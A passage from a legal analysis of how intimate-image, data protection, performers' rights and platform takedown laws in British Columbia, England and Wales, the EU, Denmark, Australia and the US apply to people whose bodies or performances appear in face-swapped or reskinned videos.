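A protection order can require an uploader, a platform or a search engine to delete the image or stop showing it. The tribunal can make one without notifying the other side, even if nobody knows who the uploader is. That suits face-swapped porn, which people often post anonymously. But an order might not get the image removed worldwide. In 2025 the tribunal fined X C$100,000 for blocking an image only in Canada, but Global News' *B.C. ruling reverses $100K penalty issued to X* reported in 2026 that the penalty had been reversed.

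To get damages, the applicant has to show that it is more likely than not that the image depicts her and that the respondent shared it without her consent. The respondent then has to prove that the applicant had no reasonable expectation of privacy. In 2026 the province raised the tribunal's maximum award from C$5,000 to C$75,000. According to the B.C. government (2026), the tribunal had by then resolved 389 of the 486 submissions received since January 2024.

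The new limit has already affected awards. In July 2026, *Man ordered to pay $20K in damages for sharing woman's intimate images* (Steacy, 2026) reported a C$20,000 award against a man who had repeatedly posted videos he took of a "near stranger". In August, a man who had shared his then-girlfriend's photographs had to pay C$50,000. *Man ordered to pay $75,000 after threatening B.C. woman with intimate images* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported an award of the full C$75,000 on 4 December.

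### An award for a body without a face

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *AQ v. BW* (2025) concerned a close-up of AQ's groin and upper thigh. BW had posted it twice on X, with an arrow pointing to blemishes and a scrawled message claiming they were signs of a sexually transmitted infection. The tribunal member, Eric Regehr, noted that AQ "is not identifiable from the image itself". He considered this when assessing the harm to her, not when deciding whether she had a claim, and still awarded her C$5,000, the maximum at the time.

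This case is the clearest support for a source person without a tattoo. But AQ's face was missing from the photograph, whereas the source person's face has been replaced by someone else's. AQ also seems to have had no trouble proving that the body was hers. BW's defence was that AQ had posted the photograph publicly, which assumed that it showed her.

Being recognised can still increase an award. In the C$50,000 case, several strangers traced the woman from her photographs and contacted her on Instagram. Daily Hive's *'Living in fear'* (2026) quotes the tribunal's finding that, regardless of how they had traced her, this "exacerbated the harm to the applicant". A performer whose followers recognise her tattoo could therefore expect a larger award than a performer nobody has recognised.

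### How does an applicant prove that the body is hers?

A birthmark may be less reliable evidence than it seems. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *MN v. OP* (2025), MN said that a former partner had photographed the two of them having sex, and that another former partner, OP, had sent her the picture to pressure her into meeting him for sex. No face was visible, but she was certain that the woman was her because of a birthmark.

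OP said the picture was a screenshot from an adult film. With a support worker's help, MN traced it to a public online video and accepted that she was not in it, though the couple strongly resembled her and her former partner. The tribunal member, Megan Stewart, found the birthmark very hard to make out and dismissed the claim.

Stewart's reasoning could cause difficulty for source persons. She held that an image must either be of the applicant or "depict" her, and that it depicts her only if a reasonable observer would perceive the person in it as her. Few observers would perceive Jennifer in a video with somebody else's face. Jennifer can answer that the video is *of* her, so she doesn't need to pass the reasonable observer test. If every applicant had to pass that test, the Act's words about unidentifiable people would have little effect, and AQ would presumably have lost a month later.

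The applicant's best evidence is probably an original file that matches the deepfake. In British Columbia, such a match could decide the case, as finding the original video did in MN's case, though it would not replace a witness under US publicity law. If a woman's former partner kept the only copy, she might have to rely on his messages or admissions instead, although the tribunal can also order people to provide information that would help remove the image.

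### Porn that the performer released publicly

British Columbia has no exclusion for commercial porn, but the privacy requirement may have almost the same effect. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *AQ v. BV* (2025), AQ complained that BV had put an intimate image of her in a blog post, but she had posted the image publicly herself on a large social network. The tribunal held that anyone who does this "forfeits any reasonable expectation of privacy", however upsetting it is to see the image again.

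The B.C. government's public guide, *Intimate images and consent*, says people can still expect privacy in an image they have shared themselves. On Regehr's reading, someone who texts a photograph to a partner can rely on this advice, but someone who posts one publicly cannot. Jennifer, who made her videos for publication, would probably lose if the tribunal looked at the original.

The performer could argue that the tribunal should look at the deepfake, which she never released. An earlier award, *AQ v. BT* (2025), gives this some support. The Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded AQ, a trans woman, C$5,000 because an anti-trans activist had posted a picture of her head on a masculine body. Since the body wasn't hers, her reasonable expectation of privacy must have been in the altered picture. If altering an image can create something private for the person whose face is added, perhaps it can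 do so for the performer too. But the tribunal did not publish its reasons for treating the picture as an intimate image, and it may not accept that an edit restores privacy in a scene the performer had already made public.

A creator who sells videos only to subscribers has a better case. She has shown them to many people but not to everyone online, and the respondent would have to prove that she no longer had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the US federal laws, selling them might be enough to defeat her claim.

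The tribunal's answers to these questions may be hard to find, because it keeps most protection order decisions private and, since the 2026 amendments, no longer has to publish its damages decisions.

### England and Wales: shown, or only apparently shown?

The *Sexual Offences Act 2003* makes it a crime in England and Wales to share a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show, another person" in an intimate state, if that person does not consent and the sharer does not reasonably believe that they do. Since January 2024 the Act has treated an altered image as a photograph or film if it looks like one.

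Case A seems to fit both parts of the quoted phrase, because the video shows the source person and appears to show the film star. The wording doesn't require viewers to know whose body they are seeing, so the source person could be a victim whether or not she has a tattoo. A defendant might argue that a film does not "show" somebody it disguises, and no reported English case seems to have decided the point. The court would also have to be sure that the body was the source person's, a much higher standard than British Columbia's.

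It is a more serious offence to share an image to cause the person alarm, distress or humiliation, or for sexual gratification. An editor who never thought about the source person did not intend to humiliate her. But the gratification offence covers someone who shares the film so that they *or another person* can obtain sexual gratification, regardless of what they felt about the source person. Most deepfake porn is shared for that purpose.

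The Act exempts people who share a film that had already been shared publicly with the consent of the person in it. Jennifer could argue that she agreed to publish a different film. The exemption concerns the film itself, so this argument is a little stronger than it would be under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose exclusion concerns what the image depicts. But a court might treat the deepfake as an altered copy of the film she had agreed to publish.

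### England's offence of creating a deepfake

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. These offences came into force on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*. Helen Holder, a partner at KANGS Solicitors, explains that the image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person and must appear to show them in an intimate state, but it must not be *only* a photograph or film of them.

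That last condition describes a hybrid edit well, because the deepfake contains real film of the source person and a software-generated face. But she would also have to show that the deepfake *appears* to include film of her. She could argue this if people would recognise her tattoo. Without a recognisable tattoo, the image appears to show only the film star. Identifiability therefore probably matters more for this offence than for the sharing offences.

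Other parts of the 2003 Act can cover an image of an imaginary person, but *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, the part of the 2025 Act that contains the new offences, rules this out for purported intimate images. If an editor puts an invented face on a performer in a sex scene, there is no second victim, so a prosecution would depend on whether the performer herself appears to be in the altered scene.

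Old contracts could also be a problem. General consent is enough under the law if it covers the particular act, so an editor with a studio's permission might rely on a blanket release the performer signed years ago. New York's law would instead require a signed agreement describing the explicit material.

### The EU directive

EU governments have until 14 June 2027 to put Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, into national law, according to Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world*. Prosecutors can't charge anyone under the directive itself, so a victim's legal protection will depend on the wording each country chooses.

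In the text published by the Council of the European Union (2024), Article 5 requires countries to criminalise two kinds of publication:

- **Real material:** making images of a person's sexual activity or intimate parts available to the public without their consent.
- **Manipulated material:** producing or altering images so that a person appears to be engaged in sexual activity, then making them public without that person's consent.

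In both cases the conduct must be likely to cause that person serious harm.

The film star in Case A is a typical victim of manipulated material. The source person has a better argument under the rule on real material, because the body and the sexual activity are hers. Neither rule expressly requires her to be recognisable, but if nobody can recognise her, a defendant will argue that serious harm was unlikely. A tattoo would help her show a likely risk to her reputation or safety. Without one, she would have to rely on the distress of knowing how somebody had used her body, as Jennifer describes.

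Article 5 doesn't exclude commercial porn or require an expectation of privacy. A performer could argue that she agreed to publish the original scene but not the deepfake, and national courts would have to decide whether her earlier consent covers an altered copy. The directive sets only a minimum, so countries can go further, for example by criminalising the making of a deepfake that nobody publishes, as England and Wales have done.

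### Australia's two laws

In 2024 Australia replaced its federal offence of sharing private sexual material. The new offence covers anyone who uses a phone or internet service to transmit material that "depicts, or appears to depict" another adult in a sexual way, if the sender knows that the person does not consent or is reckless about whether they do. *Australian government targets sexually explicit deepfakes*, a note on the bill by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, says the offence applies whether or not the material has been altered with technology.

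As in England, the source person can argue that the video depicts her and only appears to depict the film star. She has an advantage here if she is a porn performer, because Parliament repealed the definition that limited the old offence to private material. A defendant could still rely on an exception for transmissions that a reasonable person would consider acceptable. That exception would probably protect somebody who shares a link to an ordinary porn film, but it is a weak defence for an editor who used the film to humiliate another woman.

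The prosecutor may have more difficulty proving the sender's state of mind. The person who replaced the face knew the footage showed a real performer and could hardly assume that she had agreed. Someone who received the finished video and sent it on might never have thought about her. Courts are likely to take that difference seriously because the maximum sentence is six years.

The Online Safety Act 2021 lets Australia's internet regulator, eSafety, take civil action over intimate images. It also covers altered images that depict or appear to depict a person, but only where an ordinary reasonable person would expect privacy, so performers face much the same problem as in British Columbia. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 in a case that eSafety had brought over deepfakes. The victims were prominent Australian women whose faces he had used.

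The table compares how these laws might apply to Case A. The last column concerns a performer who had already released the original scene to the public.

| Law | Source person with a tattoo | Source person without a tattoo | Performer who released the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Covered | Covered if she can prove the body is hers | Probably not covered |
| England and Wales, sharing | Probably covered | Arguably covered | Exempt if the deepfake counts as the same film |
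| England and Wales, creating | Arguably covered | Probably not covered | Depends on what she agreed to |
| EU directive, real material | Probably covered | Serious harm is harder to show | Depends on national law |
| Australia, federal offence | Probably covered | Arguably covered | May be covered |

### Bans on the tools

Britain has also begun to regulate the software. *Purported intimate image generators*, a section of a 2026 Act, criminalises making or supplying a tool for creating purported intimate images. The obvious targets are nudify apps, which alter pictures of clothed people to make them appear nude.

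The offence uses the same definition of an image as the creation offence, so it could also cover a tool designed to put real people's faces into porn. That is wider than Minnesota's ban, which concerns newly exposed body parts. The offence could help source persons by making such tools harder to get, but its main aim is to protect the people whose faces users add. A tool that puts only *invented* faces on porn performers might fall outside it.

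### Would dropping identifiability invite false claims?

*MN v. OP* shows what could go wrong. MN had accused a former partner of photographing her during sex and sharing the picture, but he had done neither. If she had not found the film, he might have had to defend himself over a picture of a stranger's body.

But a rule requiring a recognisable person might not have prevented the mistake, which began when MN thought she recognised herself. The couple in the picture looked very like her and her former partner, and she thought she saw her own birthmark. Tracing the picture's origin showed that she was wrong. The case is therefore a better argument for requiring strong evidence of who was filmed than for requiring a recognisable person, though one case can't show how common such mistakes are.

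British Columbia's fast procedure adds to the risk because the Civil Resolution Tribunal can order a website to remove an image before anyone has had a chance to object. Anyone affected can then ask the tribunal to cancel the order. *Re X Corp* (2025) records that, in the dispute that led to the fine against X, the tribunal had already cancelled the part of its order concerning one image at the request of someone who was not a party.

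A harder objection to answer is that people need to know in advance whether they are breaking the law. Someone who posts a recognisable woman's picture at least knows whose consent to ask for, but someone who reposts a video of an anonymous body may be unable to find out who she is, let alone whether she agreed. An order to delete the video seems a small burden for the sake of protecting her. A large damages award would be harsher, although the uploader could try to prove an honest and reasonable belief that she consented.

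For a criminal conviction, however, a legislature that wanted to protect people who are unrecognisable in altered footage could require proof that the defendant knew the video showed a real person's body and that someone had replaced her face. The editor would know both facts, but someone who innocently reposted a convincing deepfake would not.

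## Do European data protection and performers' rights fill the gap?

European data protection law and performers' rights fill part of the gap. Under data protection law, a source person can complain that somebody put her original video through editing software, even if nobody would recognise her in the result. Performers' rights let her object to copies of her recorded performance, even if she does not own the footage, but usually not to imitations of it. A bill that Denmark's culture minister introduced in October 2026 would also cover digital imitations, and it may offer more to the dancer in Case C than any of the laws discussed so far. None of these rights is limited to sexual material.

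### Editing the original video

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and the UK has kept a very similar law. The GDPR covers "personal data", meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Paige Davis's original car video is personal data because it shows her face. Downloading and altering it both count as "processing", and the editor needs one of six legal grounds to do either.

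Davis did not consent, so the editor would probably rely on the GDPR's "legitimate interests" ground. The editor would have to show a genuine interest, a need to use this video to pursue it, and that Davis's own interests do not outweigh it. Making money can be a legitimate interest, but an editor who wants a clip of a woman talking could film a new one or pay someone to appear in one instead of using Davis's. The fact that Davis had posted the video publicly doesn't help the editor much either, because the GDPR has no general exemption for public information.

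The rabbit's maker would also need a legal ground for processing Kjetil Krogstad's original video. A court that followed this reasoning would reach much the same result as the Beijing court did for the costume models.

The GDPR covers editors based in Europe, but covers those elsewhere only if they offer goods or services to people in Europe or monitor their behaviour. Krogstad is Norwegian, but if the rabbit's maker works from another continent, Krogstad's claim might depend on whether the account's course was aimed at people in Europe.

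### Is the finished clip still her data?

The answer may differ from person to person because of a case about a failed bank. After Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors whether they should be compensated. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte might receive their comments. According to Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB*, a lower court partly annulled that finding because Deloitte had no realistic or lawful way to identify the commenters.

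The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set aside the lower court's judgment on 4 September 2025. It held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions, and that an organisation's duty to inform people of who will receive their data depends on what it knows when it collects the data (Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025)). But the Court also accepted that coded data may not be personal data for everyone. Its status can depend on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*.

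In a hybrid edit, the new face works rather like the code. Whoever edited Davis's footage is in the SRB's position. They have a copy of the original and probably her username, so for them the finished clip is still data about Davis. Someone who reposts the clip is more like Deloitte and may never have heard of her.

Davis is in a stronger position than the bank's creditors, though, because the original footage, which identifies her, is public. Her voice is also in the edited clip, and a friend and a follower recognised her unprompted. The opinions she expresses are her own, which should satisfy the Court's test for information that relates to a person.

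Under data protection law, identification can also depend more on outside knowledge than it can under US publicity law. The racing driver Donald Branson lost his claim because people could identify him only if they already knew about the crash. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice held that information can be personal data even if somebody must combine it with information held elsewhere to identify the person, provided they have a reasonable way to get the additional information. The rabbit video could therefore be data about Krogstad if a viewer can easily find Krogstad's original and see that the rabbit's steps match.

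A court would still have to accept that a record of the dancer's movements relates to him after the software has transferred them to a rabbit. His dance seems at least as personal as a creditor's comment on a bank, but the Court was not considering a case like this, and no reported European ruling seems to have applied its reasoning to reskinned video.

### Getting it erased

If someone has processed a source person's data unlawfully, she can ask them to erase it, complain to a regulator for free, and sue for compensation, including for distress. But these remedies may not apply to the finished clip if it is no longer her data. A court could then find that the maker of the rabbit clip had misused Krogstad's original video, order the maker to delete that file and pay compensation, and leave the rabbit clip online.

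The GDPR exempts "purely personal or household" activities, which would probably cover someone who swaps a face for fun and keeps the result private, but would not cover someone who posts it for anyone to see. The Court of Justice decided this point in 2003, in a case about a Swedish woman who had written about fellow church volunteers on her web page.

European countries must provide exemptions from data protection rules for artistic and journalistic work where these are needed to protect free expression, but the details vary. In the UK, for example, the publisher must reasonably believe that publication is in the public interest. A cartoonist who makes a rabbit deliver a politician's speech has a good argument for an exemption, but the argument is much weaker for someone who changes a stranger's appearance in a dance video to promote a course.

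In practice, anonymity may defeat more claims than any exemption does. The law gives Davis rights against whoever decided how to use her data, but she has to identify them first. An English court can order a website to identify an anonymous uploader, but getting the order costs money, and it won't help if the site never knew who the uploader was. The Court of Justice's *Russmedia* judgment, which held a marketplace's operator responsible for personal data in a user's advertisement, suggests that she may sometimes have a claim against the platform instead.

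Bosher (2026), in *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?*, concludes that privacy and data protection law are unlikely to help against most deepfakes in the UK. That seems too pessimistic about data protection in Case B. Bosher's main objection is that people usually can't expect privacy in public. This is a problem for English privacy claims, but the GDPR doesn't require an expectation of privacy.

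### Rights in a recorded performance

European performers have rights in recordings of their performances that are separate from the copyright in the film. Under EU law, others need a performer's consent to record a live performance, copy the recording or put it online. UK law is similar. In Europe, someone like Cindy Garcia, who could not claim copyright in her five seconds of film in the US, could therefore start with a performer's right of her own.

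Film contracts usually transfer performers' rights to the producer, and some countries presume a transfer if the contract doesn't mention them. A porn performer who signed everything over to a studio might therefore have little more control over copying in Europe than in the US.

Performers' rights also concern the actual recording, so they offer more protection in Case B than in Case C. An editor who keeps Davis's voice and body has copied the recording of her performance, even if the face has been replaced. The rabbit's dance is an imitation, and performers normally cannot stop people from imitating a performance, so Krogstad could object only if his video was copied in making it.

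A source person must also count as a performer. The 2012 Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances includes actors, singers, musicians, dancers and others who perform literary or artistic works. Krogstad and the guitarist Sophie Lloyd would qualify easily. An influencer delivering a script probably would too, and the countries that agreed the treaty accepted that a performer may improvise the work. Whether Davis qualifies would depend on what she was saying in the car, because a comic monologue is easier to call a literary work than a chat about her day.

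Adult actors are harder to classify. Someone who plays a character in a porn film with a plot is acting, but a court might not regard unscripted sex as the performance of a work. In 2013 a Munich court ruled that films that showed only sexual acts were not copyright works. That ruling doesn't help the actors' claim to be performers, though it doesn't settle the question.

### Objecting to a distortion

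Article 5 of the Beijing Treaty gives performers two "moral rights", which they keep even after selling their economic rights. They can claim to be named as the performer, and they can object to distortions or other modifications that would harm their reputation. Both rights seem well suited to people whose footage belongs to someone else. If a studio that owned one of Jennifer's videos sold the right to put another woman's face on her body, Jennifer might still be able to object.

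But the change must harm the performer's reputation, and the treaty's negotiators agreed that it must do so objectively and "in a substantial way". The tattoo in Case A therefore matters here, as it does in a false light claim. Without such a tattoo, a performer would have to argue that the law should presume the harm.

The right to be named has no such test. It would fit Lloyd's objection that "Mila Vasari" gets the credit for her playing, but a court might apply the treaty's exception, which allows a name to be left out where the type of use requires it.

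These rights do not help everywhere. The treaty took effect in 2020 and its members include China and Japan, but the US, the UK and the EU had signed it without ratifying it by the end of 2024. British performers already have moral rights in live performances and sound recordings, but not in films. Lloyd could therefore object more easily to a damaging distortion of an audio track than to an alteration of the video.

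### Denmark's two new rights

The Danish culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on digital imitations on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Somebody had turned a photograph from Stampe's own profile into a video in which she appeared to speak.

The bill follows a political agreement from June 2025 and has missed one planned start date, 1 July 2026. Before the bill went to parliament, Denmark sent the European Commission its culture ministry's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which proposed two separate rights. The October bill keeps both, but its details may differ from the draft's.

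| | Personal characteristics (section 73a) | Performances (section 65a) |
|---|---|---|
| What others may not share without consent | Realistic digital imitations of someone's physical characteristics, such as appearance or voice | Realistic digital imitations of a performance or artistic presentation |
| Who is protected | Everyone, including foreigners | Performers and artists who are citizens or residents of a European Economic Area (EEA) country |
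| Satire and parody | Allowed, unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers others' rights or interests | Subject to copyright's usual exceptions |
| Damages under the Copyright Act | Not provided | Available if the infringement was deliberate or negligent |
| Court order to remove the imitation | Available | Available |
| Duration | 50 years after the person's death | 50 years after the performer's death |

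Neither right would carry a criminal penalty, according to the law firm Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, so the person imitated would have to bring the case. The ministry mainly wants to make the imitations unlawful so that people can have platforms remove them under existing EU rules.

### Is a performance with a new face an imitation?

In Case B, the rule on personal characteristics leaves Davis with much the same problem as the US NO FAKES Act does, because software generated only the new face, which doesn't imitate hers.

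Davis's protection could depend on the software. An older face swap keeps most of the original picture, but many video generators redraw every frame, including the parts that look unchanged. If the tool redrew her body and gestures, the clip would contain a digital imitation of them, and her followers could recognise it. It would be odd for her protection to depend on this, because clips made either way could look identical.

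Krogstad has a better argument under the rule on performances. It covers realistic imitations of a *performance* and does not say that anyone must recognise the performer. The rabbit does not look like Krogstad, but its dance may be a very realistic imitation of his. As a Norwegian, he is also a citizen of an EEA country. Of the laws considered here, this rule comes closest to protecting movement alone.

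The rabbit's maker could reply that "realistic" describes the whole video, and that viewers know a rabbit dancing with a cup of tea isn't real. The draft's explanatory notes give this some support, because they cite concerns about people copying an artist's "personal characteristics, including voice and appearance". Legislators were probably thinking of a fake concert by a recognisable singer. But they wrote a separate rule for personal characteristics, and the rule on performances would add much less if it also required an imitation to include the performer's appearance or voice. Krogstad's reading is at least reasonable, and a court could adopt it without stopping anyone from learning his steps, because the rule covers only digital imitations.

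Lloyd's case shows how arbitrary the nationality limit could be. "Mila Vasari" looks human, so Lloyd's realism argument is easier to make than Krogstad's, but Lloyd is British and would not be covered unless she lived in the EEA. The Brazilian guitarist Mari Zaghete would face the same limit. Both could use the rule on personal characteristics, but an invented player's face and body do not imitate theirs.

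The draft would also give artists who do not perform literary or artistic works the same rights over recordings as performers, which might help a creator whose act is not dancing, music or drama. Davis would still have to persuade a court that talking in a car was an *artistic* presentation.

### A Danish crime that may already apply

Denmark already has a criminal offence that fits source persons surprisingly well. Section 264e of its Criminal Code prohibits sharing material in which information about a person, such as their name or image, "has been used to improperly manipulate that person's appearance". The material need not be sexual, and the penalty is a fine or up to six months in prison.

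The ministry gives the example of a victim whose face someone edits into a video, so legislators were evidently thinking of the person whose face is inserted. But an editor who replaces Davis's face has also used an image of her to manipulate her appearance. Krogstad could argue that turning him into a rabbit does the same to him.

A defendant would argue that the offence belongs to a section on identity theft, and that hiding someone's identity is not stealing it. It is also unclear what counts as "improper", since the rule allows for parody and art. Even if the source person's reading of the wording is right, she would normally have to bring the prosecution herself, because public prosecutors act only in certain cases.

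### Is copyright the right place for identity?

Denmark's proposal would put the new rights in its Copyright Act. A parliamentary question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025) cites Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch law professor, as calling this the right idea in the wrong legal framework. According to the question, copyright usually encourages people to share creative work through licences and payment, whereas the proposal is meant to stop people from sharing imitations.

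A right that people can sell may end up with whoever has the better lawyers. Performers who signed blanket contracts for their footage might also sign away their likeness. But copyright already has removal procedures that platforms understand, and a source person who wants a video taken down may not care which statute provides the right.

Satire is a more immediate problem. A separate question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* cites a warning from the Danish think tank Justitia that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", which makes it hard to know when satire loses its protection. Stampe told B.T. that the courts would have to decide and conceded that the line would be hard to draw. The warning applies mostly to fakes of recognisable politicians; a rabbit that does Krogstad's dance to attract customers, for example, is not obviously satirising anyone.

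Other European countries have taken different approaches. IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) describes a French offence of sharing AI-generated content that represents someone's image or words without consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or is stated to be. Italy introduced criminal rules in 2025. Europe has no common personality right that a source person could rely on in every country.

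### A British personality right

The UK has no general right to one's own image, as a court confirmed when Rihanna sued Topshop over a T-shirt with her face on it. She won with a claim of "passing off", which stops traders from misleading customers about who made or endorsed their goods.

An earlier passing off case involved a real photo that was partly altered without AI. As Bosher recounts, a radio station edited a picture of the racing driver Eddie Irvine holding a phone, replacing the phone with a branded radio. Irvine won because the altered picture falsely suggested that he endorsed the station. But if the station had replaced his face instead of the phone, customers would hardly have thought that he was endorsing anything.

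Trade marks offer limited protection for movement. The runner Mo Farah registered his "Mobot" victory pose, and a performer with a signature gesture might do the same. Registration would cover the gesture's use as a sign for goods or services, but it would not give Krogstad ownership of a whole dance.

Bosher proposes an automatic personality right within UK copyright law, lasting until 70 years after death, with exceptions for free expression. People could not waive the right, which could be valuable to porn performers and answers part of the objection that identity rights would pass to studios.

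Much would depend on how the ban on waivers worked. The television comedy *Deep Fake Neighbour Wars* replaced its performers' faces with those of celebrities. Producers of such programmes need to know that actors who agree to the edit cannot object after filming. A sensible version of the right would let people consent to a described edit but make a blanket release for every future use unenforceable.

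A personality right might also give no added protection to the most thoroughly erased source persons. Davis's voice is part of her personality on almost any definition. Krogstad's timing is less clearly part of his, unless people know him by it, so he may need a right in his performance rather than his identity. The Danish draft is useful here because it separates the two rights.

The UK government has not adopted Bosher's proposal. In its consultation on copyright and AI, which opened in December 2024, the government asked whether the law dealt adequately with digital replicas but did not propose a personality right.

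### Labels do not give the source person a claim

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate images, sound or video to mark the output in a form that computers can detect. People who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The disclosure requirements are lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work.

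Under the Act, a deepfake is content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear genuine. The video in Case B probably qualifies, since it looks like a real woman in a real car. The rabbit may not, because few viewers would mistake it for a real one.

The label that Article 50 requires is for viewers. It does not have to name Davis, and the editor does not need her permission. An editor who labels the video properly has complied with Article 50 even if Davis dislikes the result. In France, a clear label could even take a clip outside the offence of sharing AI-generated likenesses.

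Labels might make the loss of credit worse. If "Mila Vasari" were labeled as AI-generated, viewers would know she did not exist, but they might also conclude that no human had played the guitar.

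## What must platforms remove, and what do they remove in practice?

A porn performer may be able to make a US platform remove a face-swapped video even if nobody committed a federal crime by posting it. Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Its removal rules omit two of the tests that make its criminal provisions hard to apply to source persons. Cases B and C are not sexual, so those creators depend mostly on copyright complaints and on each platform's own rules. Ordinary reports under those rules have worked badly, partly because a reskinned video usually isn't presented as showing a real person.

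### How a removal request works

The person in the image, or someone she has authorised, writes to the platform. Under the text that U.S. Congress passed, the request must include:

- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image "is not consensual", with any information that would help the platform check this
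- contact details for her or her representative.

The platform has to remove the image as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after receiving the request. Within the same period it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these duties. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC recommends letting people report an image directly from the post where it appears, giving each request a tracking number, and explaining any refusal. People can file a request even if they have no account on the platform.

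The rules apply to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host users' own material, and to any site that regularly publishes NCII as part of its business. A studio's streaming site would normally fall outside them because the studio chooses what appears there, but a site that specialises in celebrity deepfakes would be covered even if it chose its own content. The law professor Jess Miers, in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, thinks the rules probably cover search engines as well. That would help performers whose videos are hosted abroad, beyond the practical reach of US law. But a search engine is not obviously a forum for users' material, so a court might disagree.

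### A valid request without a crime

Both of the Act's crimes exclude anything that a person voluntarily exposed "in a public or commercial setting", which is the main obstacle for porn performers. The removal rules have no such exclusion and cover any intimate image that "includes a depiction" of an identifiable person, if somebody published it without that person's consent. Jennifer agreed to publish her own video but not the deepfake, so she could truthfully sign a removal request.

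The removal rules also omit the resemblance test, which Jennifer would fail because the deepfake does not look like her. A removal request requires only that the video include a depiction of her. One video can depict two people, so she and the woman whose face the editor added could each request its removal.

The removal procedure probably isn't limited to unlawful publications. This matters for deepfakes made from commercial scenes, because publishing one may not be a crime against the performer. Congress wrote the commercial exclusion into the crimes but not into the removal rules, and Miers also reads the removal rules as potentially covering more material than the crimes do. A platform could argue that the procedure is narrower because the Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith when "unlawful publishing" is apparent, but that protection applies whether or not the publication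 turns out to be unlawful.

Jennifer would still have to be identifiable, because the removal rules use the same definition as the crimes. If she has no distinctive tattoo, a moderator who sees another woman's face may reject her request.

Jennifer might still get the deepfake removed. A platform that wrongly refuses a request risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088, while one that removes a video in good faith risks very little. If she sent a side-by-side comparison with her original, a cautious platform might take the deepfake down without deciding whether she is identifiable in it. No published figures show how often that happens.

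Filing a request can be risky for someone who has kept her past work private. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) warns that a complaint could leak a victim's private information and harm her again. Jennifer, who now works as a psychotherapist and spoke to reporters under a pseudonym, might not want a platform to hold her legal name beside a link to porn. The Act lets a representative sign the request and supply their own contact details instead. A lawyer or an anti-piracy company could deal with the platform for her, though the platform may still ask for proof that the representative acts for a real person.

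### Copies that are not identical

The duty to find copies covers only *identical* ones. If the editor crops the deepfake, mirrors it or replaces the film star's face with another star's, Jennifer will probably have to file again. The law firm Orrick notes in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that even for exact copies, it is unclear what counts as reasonable efforts.

The FTC encourages platforms to use hashing, which turns a file into a short code that software can compare with others. With a simple hash, any change to the file produces a completely different code. A "perceptual" hash changes less, so it can catch a copy that someone has cropped slightly or saved at lower quality. The FTC suggests that platforms share the hashes of adults' images through StopNCII.org, a service that helps other companies block them, but the Act doesn't require this.

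Looser matching could harm performers, because a face-swapped video is nearly the same as the original. If the film star reports the deepfake and the platform removes every close match, the performer could lose her own video, which she may be selling. Limiting the duty to identical copies avoids that mistake but leaves her to report every new edit. A platform could do better by searching for near matches and checking whose face appears in each before removing it.

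### What the FTC has done

The FTC can treat a platform's failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice, even if the platform is run by a non-profit organisation. Shortly before the deadline, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X. The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* mostly repeats the guidance for businesses. When enforcement began on 19 May, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or provide no way to make them.

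The next day, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, after its staff found no process on their sites for requesting removal. The FTC told each company to get in touch within 48 hours to discuss how it would comply. The letters were not formal findings that the companies had broken the law.

FTC staff can easily see that a website has no removal form, but they will find it much harder to judge whether a platform wrongly refused a request, especially one from a woman whose face is not in the video. The first warnings also concerned reverse edits, which usually have no identifiable source person.

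The FTC was still inviting complaints on 23 September, when it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The agency does not appear to have announced a penalty under the Act or said how many complaints it has received. The victims' law firm C.A. Goldberg had raised concerns that budget cuts would leave the FTC unable to enforce the law effectively. The lack of a reported penalty after six months doesn't prove the firm right, since investigations take time and companies may have complied after a warning.

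### Could false reports remove performers' lawful work?

Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told MIT Technology Review that people could use the Act against consensual porn by reporting it as NCII. Eric Goldman went further, saying the Act "allows for the coordinated effort to scrub adult content from the internet." He pointed to Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's conservative policy blueprint, which aims to remove porn from the web.

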